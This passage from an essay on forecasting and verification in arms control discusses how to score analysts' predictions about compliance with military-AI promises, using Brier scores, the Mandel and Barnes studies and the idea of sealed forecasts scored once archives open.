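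When the parties can't agree on a referee, forecasters can predict each party's ruling separately. An analyst might say there is a 90 per cent chance that Beijing will declare that China kept its promise on military AI, and a 50 per cent chance that the State Department will agree. Both forecasts are easy to score. The scores measure how well the analyst understands the two governments, which is useful to a negotiator, but they don't measure how well she knows what the Chinese armed forces are doing.

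### The objection that scoring rewards what is easy to measure

All three questions are easier to answer than the ones negotiators care about most. Critics of scoring worry that analysts who know their bosses are scoring them will focus on the names of auditors and neglect whether the audits work. Analysts could also protect their records by making difficult forecasts too vague to score. The Canadian studies show that many forecasts can go unscored even when nobody is trying to avoid scoring. In the 2014 study, about 16 per cent of the unconditional forecasts had no number, and about 20 per cent of those with a number had an unclear outcome. In the later study, only 2,013 of the 3,622 forecasts were clear enough to use.

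Mandel and Barnes tested whether these gaps had made their 2014 results look too good. They assigned the unclear outcomes partial scores according to the balance of evidence, which worsened the average Brier score only from 0.074 to 0.090. The analysts also distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well on important questions as on less important ones. Trivial questions alone therefore don't explain the good scores, though somebody could still observe the outcome of every question.

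A manager can reduce analysts' temptation to choose easy questions by setting the questions herself and comparing analysts only on the same ones. She should choose questions whose answers would change her mind about the larger issue. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that China would publish a rule on who must approve a strike if it meant to keep humans involved, and a 20 per cent chance if it didn't. Publication would then have a likelihood ratio of 2.5, so forecasting it would be worth an analyst's time. The Brier score would measure the accuracy of the analyst's forecast, but nothing would test the manager's guesses of 50 and 20 per cent.

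The objection is therefore correct for judgements about sincerity and secret breaches, because a negotiator who scores well on observable events may not judge these well. But if no judgements were scored, a negotiator with no skill could keep his reputation for decades.

Some of the hard forecasts could also be scored much later. Evidence about the range of Russia's 9M729 missile appeared six years after the end of the treaty that banned it, and historians eventually read Hitler's 1938 directive on Czechoslovakia. Governments could ask analysts to record numerical forecasts about hidden conduct now, seal them, and score them when archives open or defectors talk. The scores would come too late to help most of the analysts who made the forecasts, but would give their successors a base rate for judging promises about AI.
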